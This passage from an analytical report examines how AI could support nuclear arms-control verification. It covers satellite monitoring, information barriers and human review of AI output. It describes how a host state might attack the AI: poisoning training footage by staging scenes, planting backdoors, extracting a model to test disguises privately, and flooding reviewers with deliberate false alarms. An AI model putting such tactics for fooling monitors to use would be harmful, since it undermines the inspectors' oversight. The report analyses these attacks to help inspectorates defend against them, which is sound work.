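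A review panel at Sandia raised several objections in 2015. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues stress in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method proves only that objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference object they know is a real warhead, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and must keep track of it between inspections.

The method can also leak secret information. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preload, which is the negative of a secret image. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave traces of its edges, and small errors could add up over many inspections. Inspectors would normally want to see the equipment reject a fake, but that too could reveal part of the preload. The panel suggests pooling the detectors so that nobody knows which count came from where, though it isn't sure this would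 protect everything.

The panel did praise the inspectors' late choice, which also works with other detectors and means the inspectors need to check the equipment less. Like random selection among copies, it makes the host commit before knowing what the inspectors will pick.

Other researchers have tried different ways to hide the data. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment in which the shadow an object casts in a neutron beam reveals its shape and isotopes. The host adds a filter whose composition the inspectors don't know, so they see only the combined effect of the object and the filter. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) proposes running a neural network on encrypted measurements without decrypting them.

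### Machine learning on commercial equipment

Another Sandia team, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, wanted a barrier that would be ready sooner. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, they used machine learning to build one that runs on commercial systems and accepts data from common gamma-ray detectors. It identified weapons-grade nuclear material with over 90% accuracy. Using existing equipment saves years of development and lets negotiators adapt the barrier to different treaties.

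If the test included few fakes, overall accuracy could be 90% despite poor results on them, as with the rare trucks in Dahme's sound recordings. Finding weapons-grade material also doesn't prove that an object is a complete warhead.

This approach is the opposite of the one taken with the Apple IIe. A commercial computer has far too many components for inspectors to examine individually, and a trained model could contain a backdoor of the kind described earlier. Brotz argues that inspectors have to treat even commercial equipment as the host's own if the host buys it and has it ready before they arrive. Random selection would help with the hardware, but every machine would run the same model, so both sides would also have to trust the model's training data.

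### Satellites in place of inspectors

All of these instruments have to be placed next to the warhead, so they can be used only if the host country admits inspectors. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

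*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an interim agreement that countries would verify by satellite. Each side would use its own satellites, so neither would have to trust an instrument the other had handled, although the host would still control everything being photographed. The host would also have less to fear, because a satellite hundreds of kilometres away can't measure a warhead's composition or the details of its construction.

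The host would have to make its weapons easier to observe by satellite, an approach Morić and Korda call *cooperative technical means*. The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as the satellite passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes legible from space. To let the other side count warheads, the host would remove a missile's nose cover to expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

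Morić and Korda expect some hosts to try deception, such as putting a cover or an inflatable decoy in a silo to make it look empty or loaded. They suggest lighting the silos, painting missile covers in distinctive colours and placing radar reflectors in empty silos. The inspecting side would name its chosen missile too late for the host to change the number of re-entry vehicles on it. A host might also load missiles when no satellite was overhead, so satellites would need to pass more often than every 12 hours, which is about how long it takes to load one large Russian missile.

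Under the sampling formula from the section on statistics, more checks make a hidden missile more likely to be found. Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but has secretly put missiles in five. The other side has a 64% chance of finding at least one missile if it checks 18 silos, and a 93% chance if it checks 40. Morić and Korda argue that remote checks could be more frequent than visits because they disrupt a base less.

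This calculation assumes that a picture shows whether a silo is loaded, but commercial satellite pictures may not be clear enough. In one commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda couldn't tell missile canisters from protective seals. Government satellites can produce pictures about three times as sharp, but a government that published them as proof of cheating would reveal how much detail its satellites can capture.

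Satellites cannot distinguish a re-entry vehicle that contains a nuclear warhead from a decoy. This matters little under a limit on warheads, because every decoy would count against the host's total, but a host that had agreed to dismantle warheads could scrap decoys and keep the real weapons. A disarmament treaty would therefore still need something like an information barrier.

Stored warheads are harder to monitor. Morić and Korda suggest blocking bunker doors with concrete and covering access roads with compacted sand, where radar satellites could detect fresh tracks. They accept that a host might still move a few weapons unnoticed, but think it would struggle to hide a large build-up. The American government gave this view some support in January 2025, when it stated with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although it had carried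 out no inspections in Russia since Moscow suspended its participation nearly two years earlier.

On-site inspections had gaps too. Under New START, once inspectors announced which base they would visit, the host had an hour to lock it down. Morić and Korda write that this was often long enough for Russia to move its mobile launchers out.

### Doubts about letting AI count the weapons

Morić and Korda want AI to find, classify and count bombers in radar images. Sharper cameras would then read the painted codes. AI would also alert analysts to unusual activity around warhead stores. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article about attacks on AI that analyses satellite images, calls for a culture of scepticism and rejects the belief that AI understands the world much as people do. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, studies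 how biased training data might distort the interpretation of images of strategic weapons.

The host could influence that data, as it could surveillance footage, by how it parks, paints and marks its bombers. It would also have a legitimate reason to install radar reflectors, which confused a detector in the RAND simulation described earlier. The painted codes offer some protection because a person can compare them with the declared list without relying on the AI's count.

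AI could also make states less willing to sign an agreement. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that the information states need to detect cheating can also help them plan an attack. Pictures that a satellite could take anyway add no new risk, but opening silos on request does. Software that finds patterns in years of satellite pictures might also reveal a base's routines. A state could reassure its rival by showing how the software works and what it extracts from the images, but that would also help the rival work out how to deceive the software.

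## Expert assessments and studies of human reviewers

An experiment can show that an attack on AI works, but not how likely a state is to try it. Inspectorates have to rely on specialists to judge that likelihood, and the specialists have few incidents to learn from. Several specialists recommend that people check the AI's output, and researchers at Sandia have tested how well people notice its mistakes.

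### The evidence behind the assessments

One of the few explicit judgements of likelihood comes from Idaho National Laboratory and concerns nuclear security, which protects material and facilities against theft and sabotage. In *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, Eggers and Sample (2020) concluded that attacks on AI were already possible but much less likely than simpler cyber or physical attacks. They expected attacks on AI to become more likely and more frequent within three to ten years, as organisations installed more AI and adversaries became more skilled. They found no study that ranked the risks.

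The forecast covers 2023 to 2030. None of the eight recorded episodes described earlier is known to have involved an attack on a model. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because inspectorates have had few models in routine use.

Eggers and Sample also describe a real case of a simpler method. According to a 2018 US government alert, Russian hackers appear to have downloaded a small photograph from a company's public website. The enlarged image showed the models and status of the company's control equipment, and the hackers used this information in a larger campaign against the company.

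| Assessment | Subject | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eggers and Sample, 2020 | AI in nuclear security | Published research and reasoning |
| Parada and colleagues, 2024 | Satellite images and open sources | Reasoning and one old case of doctored aerial photographs |
| IAEA workshop, 2025 | AI in safeguards | Discussion with 30 outside experts |
| El-Khatib and Madani, 2026 | AI and networked sensors in nuclear plants | Hypothetical scenarios and laboratory studies |
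| He, 2026 | AI that analyses satellite images | Mostly laboratory studies |

Parada and colleagues warned that states could forge satellite images, and fakes from the 2026 Iran war have since strengthened that warning. But those fakes spread on social media, so they do not show that anyone could place a forgery in an image supplier's archive.

El-Khatib and Madani imagine one attacker who lowers the reported temperature or pressure during an emergency, so that operators delay emergency cooling, and another who sends false vibration readings to force an expensive shutdown. These scenarios are plausible but apply only partly to safeguards, because a plant's operator wants accurate readings for its own safety, whereas a host state may want inspectors to receive false ones. El-Khatib and Madani also question whether plants need the extra sensors, since their existing control systems are reliable.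 An inspectorate could ask the same question before connecting another instrument.

Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes arms control as a game between hiders and seekers. Her list of attacks includes poisoning and evasion, along with two methods of spying on a model. In *data inference*, an attacker works out what was in the training data. In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses its outputs to train a copy. Both methods leave the data and model unchanged, but a copy would let a state test its disguises in private, much as attackers in the RAND experiment used a substitute model.

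The defence that He proposes has five parts. The first is to control access to data and models and check their quality, for example with the signed labels described earlier. The others are to build robustness into the AI, monitor the system better, share knowledge of threats between sectors, and plan for adaptability and resilience. For an inspectorate, the last part could include a plan for working without a model it no longer trusts. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) had listed six parts, counting adaptability and resilience separately.

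The works that He cites include the experiment by Du and colleagues, whose printed patches had some success against cameras up to 60 m away, but not the Mojave Desert test, in which printed patches failed. He acknowledges that the security implications of such camouflage for satellite monitoring still need thorough investigation.

The IAEA's safeguards symposium in November 2026 drew about 1,000 participants. A February version of the programme, *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), listed AI deployment and data governance among its topics. Xinhua reports that at the opening the agency spoke of unprecedented safety and security risks to its work in the field, but the report contains no estimate of how likely attacks on AI are.

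### Why attackers may prefer cheap methods

Many of the laboratory attacks described earlier use a *gradient*, a calculation of how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving gradients.

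Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

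They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers rarely count the cost of such expertise. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending AI presented at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none included people's time.

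Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. Their phishing data covered only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it left out any that fooled the detector completely. A successful gradient-based attack might also look like an ordinary mistake by the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, also states that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it is not an independent finding.

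Eugenio (2024), a Sandia statistician, makes a similar criticism in her seminar slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. She calls most early research on evasion unrealistic because it assumed that attackers knew every model parameter and could change any pixel. She asks researchers to specify the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. In the cask hall, a host state's goal might be to hide one transfer. It would know the hall well but perhaps not the model, and it could move objects but not alter signed frames. Its best strategy might be to make the transfer look like routine work, which it could do without computing the model's gradients.

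Eugenio also points out that attacking an AI system may not require attacking its model. She cites a work by the artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin. Google Maps then showed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. The phones and their positions were real, but the software wrongly treated each phone as a separate vehicle.

### What a state can afford

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies need not pay for models that are harder to fool, but they make an exception for governments because a hostile state has the resources to pursue many kinds of attack at once. They also expect that as organisations improve their ordinary security, attacking the AI will eventually become the easiest option. Better seals and cameras could have the same effect in safeguards.

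Their cost model helps explain the exception. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it harder to fool, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model misjudges attacks only as often as other inputs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the two models are equally good when

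z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

In an example from Raff and colleagues, where A = 95%, p = 1% and k = 1, hardening the model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. In safeguards, attacks would probably be rarer, but missing one could be far worse. If one input in 10,000 were an attack and k were 1,000, hardening would be worthwhile even if it lowered accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the real values of p and k, and the formula leaves out the cost of training the hardened model.

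Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for an average company. The attacker they usually consider has to break in and alter data that the company has already collected, and signing the data and labels would expose those changes. A host state can poison the data without breaking in, by staging scenes at its own facility, which produces the training footage. Their rating is therefore a poor guide to this kind of poisoning, though it is more relevant to an outsider who wants to change labels.

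The risk of discovery may matter more to a host state than the price of an attack. A phisher can lose thousands of pages and still make a profit, but one exposed deception could bring sanctions on a state. Suppose a crude decoy costs almost nothing and has a 60% chance of discovery, while a computed pattern costs $5 million and has a 30% chance. If discovery would do the state $100 million of harm, the expected cost, including the price of the method, is $60 million for the decoy and $35 million for the pattern.

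But a state can also lower the risk of discovery by ordinary means, such as blaming a dark camera on a power cut. It would find a computed attack harder to test than the teams in the phishing contest did, because it cannot normally see what the inspectorate's model flags, though it might learn something from the questions inspectors ask. Eugenio advises organisations to reveal no more about a model than necessary and to be cautious with tools that explain its decisions. This is difficult for inspectors, who may have to justify an alarm to the state.

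### Whether AI agents have changed the cost

By late 2026, AI agents could find serious flaws in widely used software. The IAEA workshop had warned in January 2025 that agents could enable large-scale social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Mara Zarka of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation discussed in a conference talk how commercially available AI models may strengthen malicious actors, according to the center. Neither source estimates how much cheaper it has become to attack safeguards equipment.

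How much the saving matters probably depends on the attacker. If agents cut the cost of preparing the computed pattern in the example from $5 million to $500,000, the state's expected cost would fall only from $35 million to $30.5 million, because the risk of discovery would stay the same. But a group with a budget of $1 million could then afford the attack.

An AI agent that finds software flaws could help someone break into the computers that store labels or review footage, but it cannot put a decoy in a hall or cut a seal. If hacking becomes easier, attacks computed to fool the review software may also become less attractive, since an intruder in that software could simply delete an alarm.

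Inspectorates can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do, but they then have to fix them in equipment that may be sealed inside foreign facilities, and they may have to test each update before installing it. A flaw in an office computer is much easier to fix, so agents could help an attacker most against older field equipment.

### How people respond when the AI is wrong

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments on human reviewers, reported in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. Most participants were online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who looked for a letter T with a perfectly centred crossbar among similar shapes on a cloudy grey background. In some tests, a simulated AI aid drew boxes around supposed targets. The researchers set the aid to be right for between 50% and 95% of images.

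Without the AI aid, participants judged 79% of images correctly. They were right about 90% of the images without a target but only 72% of those with one. Their overall accuracy rose with the aid's accuracy, and even an aid that was right only half the time helped.

The more accurate the aid was, the less often participants noticed its mistakes. They also answered faster, which suggests that they were searching less carefully. Participants often missed more than half of the targets that the aid failed to mark. They were better at recognising false alarms, because they only had to look inside the box rather than search the whole image. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which each aid made only one kind of mistake.

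In a further test, participants looked for curved cooling towers in photographs of real structures. The aid was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, online workers did worse than they did with no aid. A small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia National Laboratories did no worse with a mistaken aid than without one, and benefited when it was right. Sandia also found that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most difficult images.

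The experts' results are encouraging, but there were few experts, and they already knew what a cooling tower looks like. A reviewer might find it much harder to recognise a slightly unusual cask movement. Gastelum and colleagues expect even experienced inspectors to respond more like novices when they assess unfamiliar technology. None of the participants was described as an IAEA reviewer, and no opponent chose which mistakes the aid would make.

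### What a human check can catch

An attacker would choose mistakes that people are unlikely to notice. A model with a backdoor can be highly accurate until the trigger appears, and the experiments suggest that reviewers are least alert when an aid is usually right. This accuracy therefore helps the attacker by getting the model through its tests and making reviewers less careful.

Even an attentive reviewer is of little use against data that would also mislead a person, such as images of a staged scene in a storage hall. Human review works best when the deception affects only the model, such as a faint pattern that makes it miss a cask anyone could see, though a person must still look at that image to catch the error.

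In the earlier European example, the software discarded 689 of 700 events. Suppose a host state has hidden five important events among those discarded, and a reviewer checks 69 of the 689 at random. If the reviewer recognises an important event half the time, the chance of finding at least one is about 23%. If they recognise 72% of important events, as participants did without an aid, the chance rises to about 31%. If they also check twice as many events, it rises to about 54%.

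Reviewers should probably not be told which events the model discarded, since the participants seemed to search less carefully when the aid marked nothing. An inspectorate could mix the sample of discarded events with flagged ones and remove all the boxes. Raff and colleagues also recommend random audits of a model's output, because the results put an upper limit on how common successful attacks could be. That limit may be too high for a rare event. If auditors check 300 events and find no attacks, attacks could still make up about 1% of events, or about seven of 700.

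Experts at the IAEA workshop said that AI outputs still need human validation. The Sandia experiments support this advice only if validation includes looking for what the AI has missed. A reviewer who only confirms or rejects alarms is checking for false alarms, which are easier to notice than missed detections.

### False alarms on purpose

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting a model to miss fewer targets, even though it will raise more false alarms. They expect reviewers to correct most of the false alarms by asking colleagues about doubtful ones. This makes sense for accidental errors, but the researchers warn that people may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. An adversary could try to trigger false alarms deliberately so that reviewers ignore the system.

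Eggers and Sample warn that a corrupted intrusion detection system might produce so many alerts that guards fail to identify the real intruder. A second warning is that camouflage designed to fool AI could in theory create decoys that overwhelm satellite monitoring, particularly of moving objects. Both warnings rest on reasoning, and the Sandia experiments did not test what happens when alarms arrive faster than people can examine them.

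Suppose a reviewer can examine 40 alarms a month and normally receives 20. A host state moves harmless objects around until there are 200 alarms, one of which is real. If the reviewer picks 40 at random, there is a 20% chance that the real one is among them. The inspectorate could raise the alarm threshold until only the 40 strongest remain, but the host could then make its decoys look more suspicious than the real transfer, so that the real transfer no longer triggers an alarm.

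A better response is to keep the threshold and treat the surge as a reason to visit the facility. The inspectorate could decide in advance how many alarms would trigger a visit, so that a host who floods the system receives more attention. Reviewers could also group alarms that appear to share a cause, such as reflections from one crane, and examine a random sample from each group in case the real event is among them.

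This works less well for open sources. Someone who floods the web with misleading photographs may be anonymous, and a visit to the country shown would punish the wrong party if a rival had posted them. The IAEA could instead limit the time its analysts spend on any one unverified source, and order its own satellite images of the few sites where a false report would matter most.
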